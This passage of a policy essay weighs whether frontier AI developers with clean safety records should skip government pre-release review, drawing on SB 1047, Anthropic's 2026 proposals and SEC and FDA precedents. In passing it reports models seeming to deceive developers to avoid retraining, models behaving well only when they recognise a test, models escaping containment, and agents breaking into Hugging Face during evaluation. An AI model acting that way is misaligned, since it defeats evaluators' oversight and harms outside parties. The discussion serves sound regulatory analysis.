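Finally, the firm's past conduct has to predict the safety of its next model. This is the hardest claim to defend, especially when the next model is much more capable than the last.

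### Where scarce reviewers should go

A more practical reason for exemption is efficiency. Government has few people who can test a frontier model, and reviewing a developer that always finds its own problems leaves them less time for developers that nobody has checked.

The value of a review is roughly the chance that the developer missed a serious danger, times the chance that reviewers would find it, times the harm that finding it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an established developer misses something serious in 2% of its models and a newcomer in 10%, and that reviewers catch half of what either misses. If the potential harm is equal, reviewing the newcomer's model is worth five times as much as reviewing the established developer's. But if the established developer's model could do ten times the harm, because it is more capable or far more widely used, reviewing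 that model is worth twice as much as reviewing the newcomer's.

The largest developers tend to have both the longest records and the most capable models, so there is a case for exempting them and a case for scrutinising them. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree with the exemption's supporters. They favour a high spending threshold partly because it would direct scarce regulatory attention to the biggest firms.

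The efficiency argument is stronger where a developer automatically gets permission if the agency misses its review deadline, as it would under OpenAI's blueprint and Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. An exemption would at least let an overloaded agency choose which models go unexamined. Shorter reviews for trusted firms would save some of the time that an exemption would, and the agency would still examine their models.

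### The nearest precedents in AI policy

No AI law has exempted developers on the basis of their record. The closest American attempt, in the early drafts of SB 1047, would have exempted individual models on the developer's own assurance.

SB 1047 at first required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which describes the version of 20 March 2024. To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that couldn't make the determination had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it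 down, and follow a written safety protocol. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not start training.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The developer would certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made an honest mistake would stay within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. Developers could not rely on an unreasonable claim, such as one that ignored a danger another developer had already found in a comparable model.

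A developer could also qualify by comparison. Its model had to score lower on the usual general benchmarks than a model that was already exempt, and have no greater general capability. Each model had to be weaker than the one before it, so successive exemptions could not extend to more capable models. But if the first model was exempted by mistake, all the exemptions that followed from it could be mistaken too. General benchmarks are also a poor measure of specialised dangers, so a mediocre model trained heavily on virology might have qualified. The exemption also narrowed incident reporting, so a developer would not have had to report the theft of an exempt model's weights.

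The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May with the "reasonably exclude" test still in it, as Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records. The 5 June version required the developer only to give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability.

The exemption was later dropped from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed removing it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version two days later. The committee objected that developers would certify themselves before the model existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, which called this a "catch-22" because a developer had to train the model to learn whether it qualified, but couldn't train it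 until it knew. The committee added that the bill was based on the premise that models above the threshold were risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. Its amendments required every covered developer to assess its models and, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor.

The Chamber's complaint seems overstated. Under the April text, a developer that couldn't claim the exemption beforehand could still train the model under the ordinary safeguards, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards. The committee's point about self-certification is harder to answer, though a state office could have checked the certificates. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the change made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. That is right if developers would have claimed the exemption only for harmless models, but nobody outside the companies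 could have confirmed that.

The European Union's code of practice has a narrower version of the same idea. For each kind of risk, a developer may do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. This relief also depends on the model, so a developer with a poor reputation could claim it if the comparison held. Unlike the Californian exemption, it leaves the developer's other duties largely in place.

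A plan for private certification comes closer to rewarding the firm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

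Ball proposes protecting developers from lawsuits, not exempting them from review before release. He even says a governance system should encourage developers to give models to the government for national security testing before deployment. A legislature could add an exemption from review to his plan, but the plan would then rely heavily on the certifier.

### A model clause

None of these precedents shows what an exemption based on a firm's record would look like in law. A cautious version might read:

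> The Agency may exempt a developer for up to 24 months if, in the past 36 months, the Agency has fully reviewed at least three of the developer's frontier models and found no serious danger that the developer's own tests had missed. An independent auditor must also have confirmed that the developer followed its safety framework. An exempt developer may release a model without full review if the Agency's screening tests, lasting no more than ten days, show that it is no more capable in any hazardous field than another of the developer's models that the Agency has fully reviewed. The developer must certify under penalty of perjury that it knows of no new danger and has not weakened its safeguards. The exemption ends if any of the developer's models, released or internal, reaches a capability level that the Agency has not reviewed, if one of its models contributes to a serious safety incident,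 or if the developer makes a materially false statement about safety. The developer must report any of these events within 72 hours. An honest misstatement does not end the exemption if the developer corrects it within 30 days and withdraws the affected model in the meantime. The Agency decides whether a developer or a model meets these terms and publishes its reasons, and it may fully review any model at any time. A developer may appeal, but the exemption does not apply during the appeal.

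The entry conditions guard against luck and good publicity because officials must have compared the developer's results with their own, though three models is still a small sample. The 24-month limit exists because the people and policies behind a good record can change, and a company that replaces its safety team should not still benefit from the old team's record two years later.

The second paragraph guards against a developer that assesses its own model too leniently. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. An exemption that ended when the developer discovered a new capability would give it the same reason, so the Agency runs the screening. It tests each hazardous field separately, to catch a model that is mediocre overall but strong in virology. Ten days may be too short to find an ability that appears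 only when the model has better tools or more time to work.

A new capability level ends the exemption for the whole firm, including for its weaker models, because a developer may use its strongest model to build, update or monitor the others, and a flaw in that model could spread to them. The clause covers internal models for the same reason.

The incident rule removes the exemption when an incident casts doubt on a developer's record. It also gives developers a reason to hide incidents, because they keep the exemption until someone finds out. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive with a short suspension for firms that report promptly and a long exclusion for firms that don't. The rule on false statements protects the certificates that the shorter procedure relies on, and the allowance for honest mistakes, borrowed from SB 1047, gives staff a reason to correct them.

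The Agency makes the exemption decisions because self-certification was the main weakness of the Californian exemption. It publishes its reasons, which makes it harder for officials to favour a company they like. It can also review any model, so an exempt developer can never be certain of avoiding review.

An exempt company might submit a cheaper version of an already reviewed model on 30 January and release it on 9 February, instead of waiting until 1 March for an ordinary 30-day review to end. If in May the company finished a successor that could break into networks its predecessor couldn't, the exemption would end and the successor would get the full review.

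So the clause never exempts a developer's most capable new model. It covers smaller versions and updates, which still matters a good deal because developers change their models' weights almost weekly, as Ball notes, and no agency could spend a month on every change. However, an exemption based only on the model could cover the same releases from any developer. The firm's record adds only a reason to trust its certificate and keep the screening short. Giving the record more weight would require deleting the capability limit and letting a trusted developer release a stronger model than officials had ever seen.

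### Newcomers without a record

An exemption based on past conduct favours established companies. Under the model clause, a new developer would need three full reviews to qualify, which might take two years. Until then, rivals that had qualified could release updates in ten days while it waited thirty. If earlier voluntary tests counted towards the record, the five companies that already have agreements with CAISI would probably qualify first. They would also have an interest in making it hard for others to qualify.

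One reply is that few newcomers would be affected if spending decides who faces review. Ball and Ramakrishnan chose a high spending threshold partly to spare start-ups, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a review. But if capability decides, as it does under the June executive order, a small laboratory with an unusually good model would face the full procedure while larger competitors skipped it.

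A better reply is to make the record easier to earn. The Agency could review a newcomer's smaller models on request and count those reviews toward its record, or accept tests by a foreign government's evaluators. It could also offer the ten-day screening to any developer whose model was no more capable than one the Agency had already reviewed. That would remove most of the newcomer's disadvantage, but also most of the reward for having a record.

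Supporters can fairly say that the scheme is meant to give proven firms some advantage. A developer that knows it will lose its faster releases if it makes a false statement has a reason to be careful. But the advantage should depend on conduct, and a rule that counts years in business or past releases mostly measures how long a firm has existed.

### Old records and stronger models

A developer might have handled five chatbots impeccably and still be unprepared for a model that can run a cyberattack by itself. What needs testing can change quickly, as it did with OpenAI's o1. That model performed much better than earlier ones at mathematics and coding, largely because of a different training method, and its performance depended on how long it had to think. A clean record with the older models could not have shown whether OpenAI knew how to test for these changes.

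Supporters of exemption reply that the record shows the company's habits. A developer that has published embarrassing results, delayed a profitable release or invited critics to test its models will probably behave similarly next time. The argument has some merit, since honesty and willingness to accept delay don't depend on how capable the model is. But they may weaken when more money is at stake, and a more capable model is usually worth more to release.

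Competence is less likely to carry over. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, though they note that researchers dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory. If a future model could recognise a test and behave well during it, an honest team using last year's methods would report that the model was safe. Government evaluators might be fooled too, but they would be a second group of people with different tests and nothing to gain from the release.

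## The case for reviewing every frontier model

Supporters of universal review want government evaluators to test every frontier model before release, including models from companies with spotless records. They worry that even an honest and careful developer can build something dangerous without knowing it.

### The argument step by step

The argument for reviewing every frontier model before release starts from harms that nobody can undo. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but can't retrieve stolen medical records or a pathogen recipe that a user has already copied. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed statement of the case, adds that models can spread quickly and that people can then get round the safeguards. A review after release would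 come too late to prevent such harms. The argument applies only to dangers on the scale of a weapon or an escaped model, since developers can repair most ordinary faults later.

The people harmed by a dangerous model would mostly be outside the company that released it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and that a month's review would remove the danger. The review is worth $100 million to the public. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own expected loss is only $20 million. If a month's delay would cost it $50 million, it does better by releasing the model now. Conscience and reputation give companies more reason to wait, but a company that waits may lose customers to a competitor.

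Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. Anderljung and colleagues therefore define frontier models as those that *could* have such capabilities, and advise regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might. A review limited to models known to be dangerous would miss those whose dangers nobody had found yet. Government evaluators can miss dangers too, but the possibility of surprises is a reason to add a second group of testers and more tests after release, which Anderljung and colleagues also recommend, rather than to rely heavily on a certificate.

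Finally, a company that sets its own safety standard can leave out an essential test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes an approval system for frontier AI, describes an American drug disaster of 1937. The manufacturer S.E. Massengill had its own laboratory check a new liquid medicine for strep throat. The laboratory tested flavour, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity, and the medicine passed. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

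### Compliance and adequacy

In 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law then in force, and no proposal then on offer, required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to holding back any model that scores above 80% on a test of expert knowledge about dangerous viruses. Its next model scores 85%. The company raises the limit to 90%, publishes the new framework and releases the model. An auditor who checks whether the company followed its framework will find that it did. According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them.

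ARI's claim is fair to the state laws in California and New York, but it doesn't hold for all laws and proposals. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce the risks they find. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would also give outside verifiers a benchmark for judging the largest developers' safeguards. But Trahan's summary describes a duty to hire a verifier and no general duty to satisfy it, so ARI is right about the main gap.

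ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint, would fill that gap with two checks. Examiners would assess whether a developer follows its framework, a job that accredited private bodies might eventually share. They would also assess whether the framework meets minimum federal standards, a judgement the government would never delegate. Regulators could update the standards but could not reduce the public's safety margins. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each company's practices while other officials tested its models.

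ARI wants models tested before public release but does not propose licensing each one. It says development or deployment should stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. In an emergency, officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The argument from adequacy alone supports roughly this arrangement, in which the government sets the standard and inspects the firm. The conclusion that officials must examine every new model before release also depends on the claims about irreversible harm and unforeseen capabilities.

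### Early designs for approval

Anderljung and colleagues describe several ways to get developers to meet safety standards. The lightest is voluntary certification. A government could go further by empowering a supervisory authority to identify and punish violations, or by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that self-regulation will be enough, but they treat licensing as an option and warn against both overregulating and moving too slowly. In every case, they want a risk assessment to determine whether a developer releases a model freely, with safeguards, or not at all.

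*Certified Safe* turned the licensing option into a procedure, based mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a computing threshold:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model and its timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
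2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of release and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

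In the case of the company whose model could attack a hospital's records, the regulator under this scheme might have required during training that the released model be unable to do so. The finding would then count as a failed experiment, and the company would get no card until it fixed the problem. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the NSA would examine a finished model. In the staged version, officials would already know the model by then and could compare its progress with the developer's estimates to spot a sudden jump in ability.

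The staged scheme depends on someone writing a complete list of requirements and designing a reliable experiment for each. *Certified Safe* counts both among its five main challenges. The list might be manageable for network attacks, but nobody yet has an experiment that a regulator could rely on for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The other three challenges are that companies might use unapproved models internally, a computing threshold might cover harmless models, and the procedure might slow American innovation.

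### Licensing the company as well

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed in September 2023 that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* cites their proposal, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, as evidence of support for approval. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. These conditions concern how a company works, so a developer with good programmes might have kept its licence without an official ever judging its latest model.

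Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require permission for both AI companies and their riskiest products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October but has not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need renewal after ten years, and executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

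Under Jayapal's proposal, companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them, so a charter would give a company no relief from review. Jayapal borrows the charter from banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan also use banking to argue for watching the firm more than the product, but Jayapal would have the government watch both.

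Her plan has problems that the narrower designs avoid. If Congress votes on each large company, a developer's political connections may matter as much as its safety. The framework doesn't define "AI company". It would also stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would put union representatives on their boards. Legislators who want only safety testing may not accept the rest.

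### Anthropic's June proposals

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay more forceful than the policy framework the company published with it. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and takes the FAA as the example to follow. Under its proposal, a qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorised private body, would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks.

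In the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) is more tentative about that power. It would require covered developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of enactment, but wouldn't make each release wait for the evaluator's report. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, and offers legislators several options. An agency might fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrected a violation, or restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might confine the agency to listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It might also make the agency go to court for every remedy. This court requirement, which later caused so much trouble, was already an option in June.

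Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called Anthropic's ideas far stronger than anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework's scope weakens that accusation. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so most start-ups would be exempt.

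### The draft bill and the backlash

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could halt the model.

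The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm the model could do without an order (reported in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

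This differs from approval in who has to prove the case. *Certified Safe* would make the developer show that its model is safe before release, whereas the draft bill would make the government show that disaster is imminent before blocking it. Evidence about a new model is nearly always thin, which would keep the model unreleased under *Certified Safe* but allow its release under the bill. The department would probably fail to block the model in the hospital example, since an attack on one hospital's records might injure nobody. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, observes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths.

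Critics also objected to the bill's rules for evaluators. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Ketan Ramakrishnan, co-author of the paper on entity-based regulation, called the bill "astonishingly bad". The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores pointed out that in June Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. He argued that by that standard the bill should have left state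 laws alone.

Bullock also gave the best defence of the draft. He thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in its rule-making and emergency powers, which are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because the government had cut off foreigners' access to two of its models in June. But a court can guard against favouritism without requiring proof of imminent mass casualties. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, Commerce could stop a model and then justify the order at an expedited hearing.

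Anthropic first responded that the bill represented its June framework. A spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* said it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a fuller, later reply from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the thresholds came from Californian law and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a large power, but not one so high that the power was never used. He noted that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement, but he thought officials should be able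 to stop a model first and argue later if a mistake could be permanent.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's provision on state laws, whose wording the company called "not precise enough". Cimino also said the company was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

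On 30 November, Amodei went further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes five proposed rules, including mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Licensing the third parties would answer part of Bullock's complaint. The government could also block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, which is a much easier condition to meet than an imminent catastrophe. States could pass stricter laws than the federal one. Anthropic would still have to put these proposals into a bill for legislators.

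### Which exemptions survive the argument

If the argument for universal review is right, no developer should be exempted on the basis of unchecked reports. A company can't report an ability it hasn't found, and readers judge what it does report by a standard the company wrote. Outside verification against a government standard would fix the second problem. But the verified record would cover only existing models, so it wouldn't address unexpected abilities in new ones.

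An exemption for models that add no new danger is much easier to defend. If a model is no more capable in any hazardous field than one officials have already reviewed, and its safeguards are at least as strong, releasing it exposes the public to little new danger. This assumes the developer releases it in the same way as the reviewed model. Publishing the weights of a model that had stayed on company servers would add danger even if the model hadn't changed.

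The exemption for proven developers in the previous section's model clause stays within this limit, since it never covers a model more capable than those the Agency has reviewed. Anthropic's June framework includes a safeguard that would forbid favouring a developer on grounds unrelated to the model's capabilities or evaluation record. Read strictly, this rule would allow relief because a model is less capable, but not because its developer has a better reputation.

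Other common exemptions are also hard to defend. A small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's, and the small company would pay for even less of that harm before going bankrupt. ARI and Anthropic still use spending thresholds because they assume that only rich companies can train dangerous models, though both acknowledge that this may change as training becomes more efficient. Exempting open-weight models is even harder to defend, because their release is the hardest to reverse.

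The case for review also covers models that haven't been released, because they can already do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while under evaluation. Because of this risk, ARI counts internal use as deployment. A review requirement tied only to public release would miss some of the danger.

### Minor updates

Supporters of universal review can require a full review only when a model becomes materially more capable in a hazardous field or its safeguards become materially weaker. A common objection is that universal review would waste most of its effort, because evaluators would be checking spelling fixes and cheaper copies while a new flagship model waited. That is a good objection to reviewing every version, but it has much less force against this narrower requirement.

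Anthropic's June framework uses much the same test to decide when a developer must publish a new system card. For capability, it compares the new model with any the developer has already deployed. If a legislature used that comparison to trigger reviews, a developer could avoid them by improving its models in small steps. Ten updates that each raised a model's score by 3% would leave it 34% above the starting point (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), even if no single update looked material compared with the one before. The comparison should be with the last model that officials fully reviewed.

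Someone also has to decide which changes are material. As in the model clause, the regulator could run a short set of automated tests itself on every update and order a full review when the results changed by more than a set amount. These tests would miss some dangers, especially new ones, so officials would also need to pick some updates at random for closer study. A model can also become more dangerous with no change to its weights, when its developer gives it better tools or more time to work on each task, so developers would have to report those changes too.

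## How exemptions for trusted firms have worked in other industries

Exempting proven developers makes sense only if their past conduct predicts how safe their next model will be. American regulators have relied on similar predictions, or on a company's own word, in at least five other fields. They have let large companies sell securities without a prior check, food companies judge the safety of their own ingredients, Boeing do much of the certification of its own aircraft, and approved factories in China receive controlled equipment without separate export licences. They also tried appraising makers of medical software instead of reviewing some of their products.

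The obvious way to test such a prediction is to compare two groups of similar products: those that skipped a check because officials trusted the maker, and those that went through it. Regulators have rarely done this. The FAA came closest in 2025 and 2026, when it compared aircraft built to the same designs. The other cases offer weaker evidence, mostly about how long an exemption lasted and what went wrong under it.

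### Securities: well-known seasoned issuers

A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the American public normally has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and wait while its staff decide whether to review the paperwork. In 2005 the SEC removed this wait for companies it called well-known seasoned issuers. They can file an automatic shelf registration, which covers securities they may sell over the next three years. Automatic registrations take effect on filing, without staff review, as Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework* explains, so a company can start selling the day it files.

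The entry tests are mostly about size. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Registered Offering Reform and Filer Status Simplification*, a company needs either a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $700 million or at least $1 billion of registered non-convertible debt. It also needs a year of timely reports. The SEC reasoned in 2005 that investors and analysts already watch the biggest companies closely, though a large float doesn't make a company honest.

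Under the SEC's "ineligible issuer" rule, a company loses its status for three years if it or a subsidiary is convicted of certain crimes or comes under a court or agency order for securities fraud. A company that falls behind on its reports also loses the status. But the SEC can waive the disqualification for good cause, and it has done so for large banks. In 2014 it let the Royal Bank of Scotland keep its status after a Japanese subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud over interest-rate manipulation. Commissioner Kara Stein dissented, fearing that some firms had become "too big to bar". An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure to grant waivers, since there are only a few frontier developers and the government is a customer of several.

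The exemption has lasted for more than twenty years, and several other safeguards support it. Independent accountants audit the company's figures. SEC staff must still review every listed company's regular reports at least once every three years. If a registration statement contains a serious falsehood, investors can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors, underwriters and auditors may have to pay too, unless they show that they took reasonable care.

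AI developers' system cards are subject to much weaker checks than listed companies' financial disclosures. An accountant can check revenue against bank records, using standards that all listed companies share, but there is no agreed standard for measuring whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Few laws require an outsider to check the developer's results. Financial analysts are paid to find what a company left out, and outside AI researchers do some of the same work, but often without access to the model before release. State laws punish false statements in a developer's disclosures, but a person injured by a model would usually have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and prove that the developer was careless.

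The check that the SEC waives also differs from a pre-deployment AI review. SEC staff look at whether a company has told investors enough and don't judge whether its shares are a good buy, so a good disclosure record is a sensible reason to waive the check. Reviewers of an AI model look for dangerous abilities in the model itself, and a history of complete paperwork is much weaker evidence about those.

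On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing the category for American companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026) describes a three-tier system that starts with eligibility for Form S-3, a short registration form. Companies listed on a national exchange would get more freedom in how they communicate with investors, and those with at least 12 months of reporting would also get automatic registration. The proposal would drop the $700 million test. The SEC estimates that the number of companies with the enhanced benefits could rise by more than 200 per cent (DFIN, 2026).

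The proposal rests on the theory that timely, current reporting matters more than a company's size or the length of its history, according to White & Case's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026). It would also excuse a single late filing made within seven days of the deadline (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The comment period closed on 27 July. The SEC's willingness to extend the exemption suggests that it is satisfied with the results, but doesn't show how many frauds staff reviews would have caught. If size was a poor guide to good disclosure, an AI exemption shouldn't favour developers merely for being large. But the SEC can drop the size test because smaller listed companies also have auditors and face lawsuits.

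### Medical software: the Pre-Cert pilot

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise many kinds of medical software before sale, tried something much closer to an exemption for trusted developers. In 2017 it proposed a new route to authorisation called Pre-Cert. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes this route as clearing products based on how much regulators trusted the manufacturer.

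FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program* describes a process in which the agency would appraise a company's practices, decide what review a product needed, carry out a streamlined review, and then monitor the product's performance in real use. The agency hoped that a company with a strong "culture of quality" would not have to prove the same things again for every product.

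FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes a pilot with nine companies. The agency limited it to nine because a paperwork law requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting identical information from ten or more respondents. Reviewers first went back to products they had already assessed and asked whether an appraisal of the company could have replaced some of the documents. For new products, they planned to compare mock Pre-Cert packages with the ordinary review. Every product still went through the ordinary process, so no company received an exemption.

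The FDA decided that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It found these reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel products, and it wasn't ready even to identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. By the FDA's reasoning, a new frontier model would be among the last products to exempt, because it is novel and any law that singles it out is based on the premise that it is high-risk.

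The appraisals were still useful. Some information about how a company develops software applies to all its products, so reviewers could read it once and concentrate on what was specific to each device. That supports a shorter AI review for a developer with good practices.

The FDA also learned what kind of evidence to ask for. It identified 250 performance measures in categories such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returning to an earlier version after a faulty update). It learned more from these data than from the company's written procedures. Companies at the lowest level of maturity could show that they followed their documented processes, while those at the highest could point to particular occasions when their data had led them to make a process or a device safer. An AI audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would establish only the lowest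 level of maturity.

Reviewers also had trouble with summaries. They could work with a bare statement that a company had passed or with a detailed report of the appraisal, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered. Most system cards probably fall in between, since they report test results without everything a reader would need to repeat the tests.

The FDA assumed in its Pre-Cert pilot that good companies make safer products. It never tested this by comparing injuries or failures across companies, so the pilot did not refute the idea. The sample was small, partly because the agency limited the pilot to De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support a decision.

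Existing law also prevented the FDA from requiring participants to provide more information than it already demanded. If the agency had cleared a product through the pilot under special conditions, makers of equivalent devices could have relied on the same classification, including makers nobody had appraised. The FDA concluded the programme was impractical without new legislation. It still thinks company appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews if Congress gave it the power to require those appraisals.

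### Food: ingredients that companies declare safe

A 1958 US law requires FDA approval for new food additives but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026) explains that a company can decide by itself that a substance qualifies and does not have to tell the FDA. The exemption covers a particular use of a substance, whoever makes it, so a company's record does not affect whether it applies. But as in the AI proposals, officials rely on a safety judgement by the company that wants to sell the product.

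The FDA can reject a company's conclusion that an ingredient is safe, even once the ingredient is on sale, but only if the agency knows about it. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, a plant ingredient with little history of use in American food. The FDA did not establish that the flour was the cause. It looked for evidence that the flour was safe only after people had been hospitalized. It found too little, and in 2024 it announced that tara flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

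The failure over artificial trans fats is better known but is weaker evidence about self-certification. Food makers used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of these fats, for decades before the FDA withdrew the oils' "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) status in 2015 because of the risk of heart disease. The FDA had long accepted the oils, so it would probably also have approved them in a review before sale.

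On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed to require companies to notify it when they conclude that a substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). According to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), this reversed the agency's long-standing position on mandatory notices. Petfood Industry's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification rule for animal food* (2026) quotes Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, as saying the proposal was "closing critical information gaps".

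The FDA's proposed rule would not bring back approval. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) explains that companies could sell an ingredient before submitting a notice and while the FDA was reviewing the notice. Even a company that never submitted one could keep selling, though it might attract more scrutiny, according to Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*. Companies would have to comply 18 months after the rule took effect, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious legal challenge before then.

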